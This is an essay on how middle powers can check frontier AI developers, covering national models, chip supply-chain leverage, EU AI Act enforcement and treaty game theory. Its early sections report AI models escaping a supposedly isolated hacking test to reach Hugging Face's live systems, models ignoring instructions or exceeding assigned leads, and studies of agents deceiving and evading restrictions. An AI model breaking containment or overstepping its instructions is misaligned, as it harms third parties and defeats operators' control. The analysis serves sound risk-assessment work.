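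OpenAI had an accident of this kind in July 2026. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking challenge, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated, but the models got out and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, Meta said its AI had also hacked another company.

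Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines about models "gone rogue". They argue that OpenAI's models were following the company's instructions to find a way through a computer system, and that people failed to enforce any limits. On this view, the accident was mainly a failure of containment, and any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model.

That is encouraging for a small national developer, since isolating a test costs far less than training a model. But OpenAI had much more money and experience than a typical national developer, and it still failed. A Korean startup trying to survive the next round of a government contest would probably have fewer security staff and could be just as rushed.

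A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to cause such an accident. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences that AISI described in December (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). The unreleased model may have done the hardest work at Hugging Face, so GPT-5.6 Sol might not have been able to get in alone. But Kimi K3 completed an attack on a weakly defended network by itself, and many real organisations have weak defences.

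Some trailing models also stray from their instructions. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Another security company, A Security, gave AI agents specific leads to investigate. Agents using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside their lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with under 2.5% for the other models (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. These are small lapses, but they would matter more in a model with access to real systems.

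No Chinese model is known to have escaped as OpenAI's did. The Straits Times says that Reuters identified at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents using Chinese models, but found no evidence that any had independently escaped their operators' control. These models may still be too weak to escape, or their developers may run fewer dangerous tests. Some developers may also have hidden accidents, which a state-owned developer would have an obvious political reason to do.

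### Reaching the same danger later

A developer a year behind the leaders will have models as dangerous as today's most advanced ones in about a year. By then, researchers should know more about controlling such models, and defenders will have had time to repair vulnerable software. This delay is the main reason to expect less danger from a follower than from another leader.

The Zero Energy results give an idea of how valuable the extra year is. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, and the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer a year behind OpenAI might have a similar model in late 2027. The result has limits, because AISI disabled the models' safeguards, used no human defenders and gave the models a better starting position than it intended. Even so, hospitals and banks now have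 a warning about what other developers' models may soon be able to do.

AISI calls the delay before open-weight models catch up a "preparation time" for defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview and related work before attackers had similar models. But attackers don't have to wait for a national developer that is a year behind. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models reached about half a year earlier. If that gap persists, the preparation time will run out months before the national model arrives.

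In Gan's model, a year of safety research reduces the danger of loss of control at any given capability level to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A follower that arrived a year after the leader and could use everything researchers had learned would therefore face about a third of the danger the leader faced at that level. The 36% is not a measurement, because Gan chose the learning rate to fit an illustrative scenario.

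A follower may not be able to use everything researchers have learned. Suppose safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, starting from zero. The leader reaches a dangerous capability level after t months and can use all of that knowledge. A follower reaches the same level L months later but can use only a fraction u of what researchers know by then. The follower is safer than the leader was only if

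u(t + L) > t, or u > t/(t + L).

If the leader took 12 months and the follower is 12 months behind, the follower needs to use more than half of the available knowledge to be less dangerous than the leader was. If it can use only 40%, it has the equivalent of 9.6 months of knowledge, compared with the leader's 12, and at Gan's learning rate it is about 23% more dangerous. A follower only four months behind needs to use more than three-quarters. So as a national developer catches up, it has to become almost as good at safety as the leader to avoid being more dangerous.

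Much of this knowledge could be hard to obtain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes an argument that safety research depends on frontier models, both as systems to study and as assistants that can do some of the research. The paper opposes racing and presents this as an argument people make for it. If the argument is right, followers benefit from the leaders' discoveries only if the leaders publish them. Access to the leaders' models would also help, but a foreign developer could lose it at short notice, as the June cut-off showed.

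### Whether followers make leaders hurry

The racing models mostly predict that leaders respond to close competitors, so a distant national developer should have little effect on them. It should also worry rival governments less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that people who want their country to race to AGI fear a rival gaining a decisive lead. Washington has much less reason to fear this from a French company a year behind than from a Chinese one close to the frontier.

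There is little direct evidence. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up with Mythos Preview, so it gave the model to selected defenders first. Expecting followers can therefore make a leader more careful about who gets access to its models, but this doesn't show that Anthropic trained its next model any more slowly.

Trailing developers' behaviour is also mixed. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks doesn't seem to have been enough, since Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed the safeguards. Axios also noted that Chinese models could give the public advanced hacking abilities sooner than American ones. That could make an American company feel that holding back its own model is pointless, but there is no sign yet that any company has sped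 up for this reason. Such an effect would be hard to prove because OpenAI and Anthropic already compete with each other.

Followers could matter more if the leaders wanted to pause. A follower that keeps advancing at the leaders' previous pace will catch up once the pause lasts as long as its lag. Chinese developers are perhaps half a year behind, so a Korean developer a year behind wouldn't shorten the pause that American companies could take without losing their lead. It would limit the pause if the Chinese developers paused as well.

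### Strong enough to help, strong enough to harm

Improving a trailing developer's model makes it a better check on the leader but also increases the risk it poses. The model can restrain the leader directly only if it comes close to the leader's best. A model that good is also much better than anything attackers can download, and it would be more dangerous than a weaker one if its developer lost control of it.

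| New model's general ability | How much it restrains the leader | Added misuse | Added risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the best open-weight models | Very little | Almost none, unless it has specialised data | Usually small, but depends on containment |
| Between the best open-weight models and the leader | Some, mainly through price | Small if the developer keeps the model secure; larger if it publishes it or thieves steal it | Rises as the model approaches the leader |
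| Equal to the leader | Much more | Similar to another frontier developer | Similar to another frontier developer, or higher if it is less skilled at safety |

A government that wants a counterweight to OpenAI has to aim for the bottom row, where the threshold effect no longer protects anyone. South Korea is trying to get close to that row by targeting 95% of frontier performance. A government could reasonably accept the extra danger if it thinks domination by one company or state is more likely than a catastrophic accident. But it should spend far more on safety than a government that only wants a good translation model.

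Keeping services running is an exception to this trade-off, because a backup model doesn't have to match the leader. Similarly, models behind the frontier helped Hugging Face defend itself when OpenAI's models, some of the best in the world, attacked it, although its staff also had to work hard. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack, and *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes a Chinese open-source model as part of the defence.

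Storing an existing open-weight model as a backup adds no new developer. A country that doesn't trust Chinese open-weight models could train a modest model of its own, which would add little danger as long as the country kept specialised weapons data out of the training data and isolated its tests properly. By contrast, a secret military model trained on data about pathogens could be very dangerous without giving anyone an alternative to OpenAI.

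## Leverage without a leading model: supply chains, regulation and markets

A middle power can also put pressure on the leading developers without training its own model, which might escape or help attackers. American AI companies need Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and foreign customers, and they have to obey European law when they sell in Europe. Winter-Levy considers supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But the Netherlands, which has the strongest position in the supply chain, has had surprisingly little influence over Washington.

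### From silicon to AI chip

Chipmakers start with a thin disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer. They coat it with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens under light. Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist and about half of its wafers.

A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, about 70 a year. A German laser produces the light by heating droplets of tin. Glass would absorb the light, so the machine directs it with mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego, which puts a vital part of every EUV machine within reach of US law. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and its only competitor in the more advanced type of DUV machine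 is Nikon of Japan.

TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to build processors layer by layer, and makes about nine in ten of the world's most advanced ones. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of this memory in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest.

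American companies design the leading processors and the software that engineers use to lay them out. They also make many of the machines that etch and inspect wafers. The US government therefore has some leverage over nearly every supplier in the chip supply chain.

| Narrow point | Who controls it | Approximate share | Time to replace | Possible retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | More than 10 years | US stops light sources and other parts; China restricts raw materials |
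| EUV mirrors | Zeiss, Germany | 100% | More than 10 years | US stops other parts of the machine, leaving Zeiss with mirrors it can't sell |
| Photoresist and wafers | Several companies, Japan | 90% and 50% | 1–3 years for many products | US imposes tariffs; China restricts rare earths |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 4–5 years for a partial substitute | US withholds tools, design software or arms; China blockades the island |
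| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | 80% | 2–4 years | US refuses licences for American tools at their factories in China |

The replacement times are rough guesses based on earlier projects. EUV lithography took more than thirty years to go from early research to mass production. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, though it already knew how to make the chips.

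The table does not show how quickly each threat would hurt. If ASML stopped shipping EUV machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has until they needed spare parts, and every existing AI data centre would keep running. American companies might not notice a shortage of new chips for a year or more. A halt in supplies of memory or processors would hurt them within months. Washington can cut off access to a hosted model in 90 minutes, so a middle power in a dispute with the United States would probably suffer first.

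### When a threat works

A usable threat has to involve something the other side can't quickly replace. The country making it must be able to survive the consequences, and the other side must believe the country would carry it out.

Suppose that carrying out the threat would cost the leader L, that the leader thinks there is a probability p of this happening, and that giving way would cost it K. The leader should give way only if

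pL > K.

The country should carry out the threat only if

G > C + R,

where G is what it would lose by backing down, C is its own lost trade and R is the damage from retaliation.

If losing EUV machines would cost the United States $200 billion (an invented figure) but officials see only a 1% chance of it, the expected cost is $2 billion. They won't abandon a policy they value at more than that. A monopoly makes the potential loss very large, but the threat still gives little leverage if officials think it almost certainly won't be carried out.

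In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan proposes the stricter condition that the leader must lose more than the middle power does. This seems too strict, because a country facing permanent exclusion from advanced AI might reasonably accept a larger loss than it inflicts if the alternative were worse.

### What the Dutch got for their monopoly

Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over ASML between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling advanced DUV machines to China. This would be expensive for the company, which made 45% of its 2023 sales of these machines in China.

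At first the Dutch seemed to bargain well. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports by its own toolmakers, partly to show that it would bear some of the losses. The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but the Netherlands didn't impose its controls until June, and it then let ASML keep shipping under licence until January 2024.

Dylan's interviews undermine this reading. The governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences after American officials noticed how many machines China was receiving. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of ASML's less advanced machines too. The Netherlands changed its rules to match in September 2024.

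Washington also had a stronger tool, the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". American officials had not used it earlier mostly because they wanted to preserve their alliances, and none of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

Former American officials have some incentive to say they were never afraid of an ally. The Dutch never threatened to withhold EUV machines, because they were trying to protect sales. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that controlling a chokepoint doesn't produce influence by itself, but weaker evidence about what an explicit threat would achieve.

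The Dutch case does suggest a problem with a gentler strategy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea shouldn't use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. This strategy relies on mutual dependence to encourage restraint on all sides. In the Dutch case, dependence that nobody threatened to exploit had little effect on American decisions.

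A harder test may come from the MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the Commerce Department could extend its authority to foreign machines containing American technology. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales in China are at risk. If ASML complied, China could punish it under decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions.

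The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026) and called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The language is strong, but it doesn't threaten the United States with any specific loss.

### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 shows how quickly a government can retaliate. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents, and car makers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. On September 30 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions because it feared that the company's chief executive was moving technology and production to China.

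China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Around 70% of the chips the company made in Europe went to China for packaging before customers could use them. Honda cut production in North America, and European car makers warned of shortages. China began allowing some exports again after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. A Dutch court's separate suspension of the chief executive stayed in force.

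China's threat met all the conditions. Car makers couldn't quickly approve replacement parts, the ban did China fairly little harm, and the threat was credible because the ban was already in force. The Dutch had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters but no good way to relieve a shortage in other countries' car factories. They also depended on an improvement in US–China relations that they didn't control.

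ASML's machines are much harder to replace than Nexperia's chips, and the United States might treat an ally more gently than China did. But if the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, the United States could retaliate elsewhere, by raising tariffs or restricting cloud services or military support. Other European countries would share the damage, so their governments would have a reason to press the Dutch to back down.

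Even a successful threat may work only once. Stanford FSI calls leverage a potentially "depreciating asset" because a threatened buyer looks for other suppliers. For example, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip materials to South Korea during a political dispute in 2019. South Korean chipmakers found other sources while their government paid for domestic alternatives, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. ASML's customers would find it much harder to switch suppliers, but a Dutch cut-off would give every major power a reason to try.

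### What Europe can do to a developer

Regulation has an advantage over withholding supplies because a government can order a company to change one practice without stopping all trade with it. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

The European Commission can demand information and require access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises serious concern about an EU-wide risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

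Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. For a developer with, say, $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A very profitable or determined company might pay that and carry on, though it would risk further penalties.

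The EU punishes some visible harms more severely. Its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions about frontier models. It sent its first formal information requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies do report incidents but that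 her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

In late November, several civil society organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders, urging them to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also want the EU to be able to check what companies say about their computing and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

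On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice". These talks may well solve ordinary problems faster than a court case would. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A company that knows the regulator can run only a few investigations at a time has less to fear from each threat.

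The law's reach is also uncertain. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the courts agree, the EU can act after an escape, but it would still have trouble restraining a company that kept its most powerful model for its own use.

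The EU can also use older laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That law gives the EU power over platforms that spread AI-generated content, even when the dispute isn't about the model itself.

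### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most middle powers have far weaker laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the EU alone had binding, economy-wide rules in all four areas. Japan and Kenya also covered all four but had no binding rules. South Africa had no qualifying provisions after withdrawing its draft national policy in April.

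The gap is widest for the companies that build models. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Only the EU and South Korea impose binding, economy-wide duties on developers to assess large-scale risks. Other governments that examine models directly mostly study them without regulating the developer, and almost none of their evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. Britain, for example, has no legal means of making a developer fix a model it finds to be dangerous.

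Schwab and colleagues measured laws on paper as of July 30, 2026, and left out defence and national security. They based their categories partly on the EU's Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. A country may also have influence that doesn't appear in its statutes. For example, developers voluntarily give Britain's institute early access to some models. But a voluntary arrangement is a poor check on a company that has decided to misbehave, because the company can end it.

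### The risk of being served last

Leicht thinks middle powers have misjudged what regulation can achieve. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, domestic rules only ever restrained frontier developers marginally and are now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and American officials treat controlling their own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Leicht would rather middle powers governed how people use AI within their borders.

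His warning about rationing strengthens the objection. When chips are scarce, a developer will first serve the customers who bring in the most profit for the least trouble. A country that buys little and regulates heavily may come last.

Suppose complying with a set of rules costs a developer $200 million a year (an invented figure). If the developer's annual revenue in the EU is $8 billion, compliance costs 2.5% of it, and the developer will probably comply. If its revenue in a small country is $300 million, the same rules cost two-thirds of it, and the developer may delay its next model there or leave. The small country would do better to copy the EU's rules exactly, so that the developer could comply with both at little extra cost.

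Companies have delayed product launches even in a market as large as the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch, and Meta took five months to bring its Threads app to the EU. Both companies eventually launched, so the delays are consistent with large markets having power. But a four-month delay matters more if models improve quickly, and a hospital might care more about the delay than about what the regulator achieved.

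Whether European AI rules protect people elsewhere depends on what the rules require. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can comply by writing extra documents for Europe while keeping the same model everywhere. If so, the rules would change little outside Europe, unlike privacy law, which made companies rebuild their systems. Others argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that companies that have signed it might apply those measures worldwide because separate versions for each market would be expensive. Rules that change the model are a much more valuable check on concentrated power, because they can also restrain what companies sell to people who have no vote in Europe.

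### How much a large market is worth

Leading developers publish little about where their money comes from, so any estimate of a bloc's buying power is rough. The EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada together produced about $34 trillion of the world's $117 trillion economic output in 2025. That is around half of all output outside the United States and China. (OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.)

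Alphabet and Microsoft earn about half their revenue in the United States. If a leading AI developer does the same, and its sales elsewhere are proportional to economic output, the bloc provides about 25% of its revenue and the EU alone about 16%. If the United States provides 70% of the developer's revenue, those shares fall to about 15% and 9%. Britain would add two or three percentage points to the bloc's share.

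| US share of the developer's revenue | EU alone | Five-member bloc | Bloc's spending if total revenue is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 25% | $12.5 billion |
| 70% | 9% | 15% | $7.5 billion |

Losing a quarter of its revenue would alarm any company, especially one with large debts. While chips are scarce, however, a developer could recover some of that revenue by selling the freed computing power to other customers. If the computing power that served a $12.5 billion market could earn $9 billion elsewhere, losing the market would cost the developer only $3.5 billion. The bloc's buying power is therefore greater when developers have spare chips than when demand for AI exceeds supply.

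The bloc would also need to act together. Chatham House recommends common purchasing standards and collective bargaining with AI companies. That would be easier than threatening a boycott, because members could begin with a shared contract requiring notice before a cut-off. But a member might be tempted to leave the group in return for earlier access, just as Washington could break up a joint developer by offering one country a private deal.

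The United States already leads a rival arrangement, Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. A draft State Department letter warned countries that they couldn't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's, though it is not known whether the department sent it. Brookings notes that the main target was probably a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a bloc of middle powers. South Korea would have to choose carefully because, according to *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), it is pursuing closer alignment with the United States to build its own leverage.

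### Europe's anti-coercion instrument

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law for answering economic threats, came into force in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member country change a policy. The Commission normally has four months to examine a case. Member governments then decide whether coercion has taken place, usually within about two months. They vote by qualified majority, so a single country can't veto the decision. The EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates.

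If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, or restrict services, investment and intellectual property rights. In principle it could limit what American AI companies sell in Europe, but European hospitals and businesses would then lose AI they rely on. Excluding the companies from new public contracts would do less harm to existing users.

The instrument is too slow for an episode like the June 2026 cut-off, which lasted less than three weeks. It also might not have applied. The law covers pressure intended to force a policy change, but Washington cited the risk of foreign military use and didn't demand that Europe change a policy. The instrument would fit better if the United States threatened tariffs to make the EU drop a fine against OpenAI. It could then protect the AI Act by making it costly for Washington to defend its companies this way.

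The EU didn't use the instrument in its first two years. Having it available may still deter some threats, but when a government has never used such a measure, others have to guess how likely it is to do so. That guess is p in the earlier formula, and American officials seem to have put it very low for the Dutch.

### Better terms or a real restraint

Most of these levers are better suited to improving a country's own position than to stopping abuse. Chatham House suggests that countries exchange specialised supplies for guaranteed access to advanced models. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht similarly argues that a middle power should contribute something strategically important, so that a stronger ally has a reason to share and can't easily exploit the middle power's dependence. Such a deal would be valuable to South Korea but would do nothing for Kenya, or for Americans whose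 government was misusing AI at home.

Supply restrictions could help against a government trying to gain overwhelming power if suppliers acted early. The government would need new chips to keep improving its AI, so ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could slow it down. Once it had built enough data centres and learned to make its own chips, they would have much less influence. Suppliers would therefore have to act while the evidence was still disputed, even though doing so would hurt them badly. Inspectors might also use the narrow supply chain to help verify an international agreement, which would be less dangerous than cutting off supplies.

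Regulation can address a specific abuse more directly. If an American company gave its model a hidden bias towards its owner, the European Commission could demand access, investigate and order a remedy without a rival model. Its investigators might still miss the bias, and the law would do little about a secret military system. But regulation is probably the best check that middle powers have on abuses by companies that sell in Europe.

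### Whether owning a model helps

Having its own model can make a country's threats more believable by limiting what it would lose if another country retaliated. Suppose a country would lose 50 by backing down and 30 in exports by carrying out its threat, and that the United States would retaliate by cutting off its access to American AI. As in the earlier example, the country would lose another 60 from the cutoff if it had no substitute, or 10 if it could switch to its own weaker model. Without the substitute, carrying out the threat would lose it 90 in total, so the threat isn't credible. With the substitute, it would lose 40, which is less than it would lose by backing down.

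A stored open-weight model would have nearly the same effect as a national model until it became outdated. Training a national replacement would take chips that the United States could also withhold. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* warns that trying to become self-sufficient in every part of the technology might make a country more resilient but limit its chances to build influence. Money spent on a second-rate model can't also pay for a factory that other countries depend on.

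National developers can weaken regulation. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act and proposed self-regulation, partly because they feared the rules would hold back companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A government that wants to protect a domestic developer has a reason to soften laws that would also restrain OpenAI, and American officials can more easily dismiss its enforcement of those laws as protectionism. The EU's evaluators would still benefit from people who have trained a large model, but they could recruit them from public research projects like Apertus, which have no market share to defend.

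## Whether more national programmes make international agreements harder

A government that softens its own AI rules to protect a national developer may also resist an international limit on AI. If the leading countries wanted to slow frontier development until safety research caught up, each additional national developer would mean another party to satisfy and more data centres to inspect. Its government would be tempted to let others slow down while its own developer carried on, and would face pressure from that developer, which would have a lot to lose from a limit. Supporters of national developers reply that countries with a developer would at least have something to offer in the negotiations.

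### A treaty among three developers, and among six

Nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in one. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental agreements, therefore asks whether a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

This example is modelled on his theory, but the numbers are invented. A developer that races gains 5, but the danger it creates lowers every developer's payoff by 2, including its own. If m developers race, each racer gets 5 − 2m and each developer that holds back gets −2m. A developer always does better by racing, because it gains 5 and loses only 2 from the danger it adds.

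If k developers agree to stop together, each gives up 5 and avoids a loss of 2k. That is worthwhile only if 2k is more than 5, so the group needs at least three members.

With three developers, all of them join and each gets 0. If one left, the other two would start racing again, because holding back would mean each giving up 5 to avoid a loss of 4. The developer that left would then get −1, so no developer leaves.

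| Developers | How many hold back | Each of those gets | Each racer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | — | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | All 3 (stable) | 0 | — | 0 |
| 6 | None | — | −7 | −42 |
| 6 | 3 (stable) | −6 | −1 | −21 |
| 6 | 4 | −4 | 1 | −14 |
| 6 | All 6 | 0 | — | 0 |

With six developers, three join the treaty and hold back, and the other three race. If a member left, the treaty would collapse and that member's payoff would fall from −6 to −7. If a racer joined, its payoff would fall from −1 to −4, and it could leave again without ending the treaty because the other three would keep to it. The treaty therefore has three members however many developers there are, and each additional developer races.

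The example treats all developers as equally dangerous, which overstates the danger from most national ones. If a trailing Korean developer added only 0.2 to everyone's losses, three leaders could sign a treaty without it and lose little. Newcomers make agreement harder when they come close to matching the leaders.

Lobbying can break even a small treaty. If it led ministers to also count a national champion's jobs and prestige, racing might seem worth 7 to them instead of 5. Three developers that held back would each save only 6, so none would want a treaty.

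Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the usual assumption that racing is each country's best choice whatever its rivals do. They argue that racing is more dangerous to the racer than its supporters admit, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. In the example, a developer that expected to lose more than 5 from its own racing would stop without a treaty. International talks could therefore help simply by convincing governments that the danger is real.

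### Penalties, payments and a single catastrophe

Treaty members could penalise outsiders, perhaps by refusing to sell them chips. In the six-developer example, a lone racer gains 3, so once three developers had joined, a penalty of more than 3 would bring in the rest. A smaller penalty wouldn't bring in anybody. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalised non-members by restricting trade with them in those chemicals. Members don't have to carry out the threat if it works, but outsiders have to believe it, and the countries that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain have been reluctant to use them.

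Members could also pay racers to stop. If the three members paid the three racers slightly more than 3 each, each member would end up with about −3 instead of −6, and each racer with about 3 instead of −1. But every member would prefer to be one of the countries receiving payment. A government might also start a developer partly in the hope of being paid to shut it down.

Partial agreements become useless if one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer gains 5 by racing, but every developer loses 10 if one or more of them race. If three of six developers held back, each would give up the 5 and still lose 10. Full restraint would be stable if everyone understood the danger, because a lone racer would gain 5 and lose 10. But a government that put the expected loss at only 3 would race, and the others would then have no reason to hold back.

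With more national developers, it is more likely that at least one government will not take the danger seriously enough. If each government has an independent 80% chance of doing so, all of them will about 51% of the time with three governments and 26% with six. In this case, even a weak national developer could ruin an agreement if its model were capable enough to cause the catastrophe.

### How two companies could keep a slower pace

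In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The paper also cites a statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the leading companies. A middle power with a developer trying to catch up has an obvious reason to suspect the same.

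Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g in between. A disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits, can happen only when the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves.

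The outcome depends on the danger the companies would face if they raced forever, which Fudenberg and Koh reduce to a single number, λ.

| Danger from racing | What the companies can sustain | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | λ below 0.5 |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both | λ above 1 |

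The term 1 − g is how much faster a racing company moves than safety research. Below the lower cutoff, racing is so profitable for both companies that the danger isn't worth avoiding. Between the cutoffs, both would be better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Above the upper cutoff, racing is so dangerous that a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the companies would gain less by moving faster than it.

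Secrecy makes pacing harder, since a company can race with a hidden model and build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle case, with a constant λ of 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Racing is worth only 0.34 if the rival responds at once, but almost 0.42 if the rival never notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before release. This arrangement would be particularly hard to apply to a defence ministry's secret model.

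Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they don't model a third developer. In their pacing equilibrium, a company that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits. They assume that danger depends only on the most capable model, so catching up adds none. By the same logic, a trailing Korean developer could catch up without disrupting the equilibrium, and the difficulty would begin when the leaders had three companies to watch instead of two. But the assumption understates the risk from followers, because a trailing developer can also have an accident.

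### Checking that a country has stopped

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, although they think advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but they also need to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

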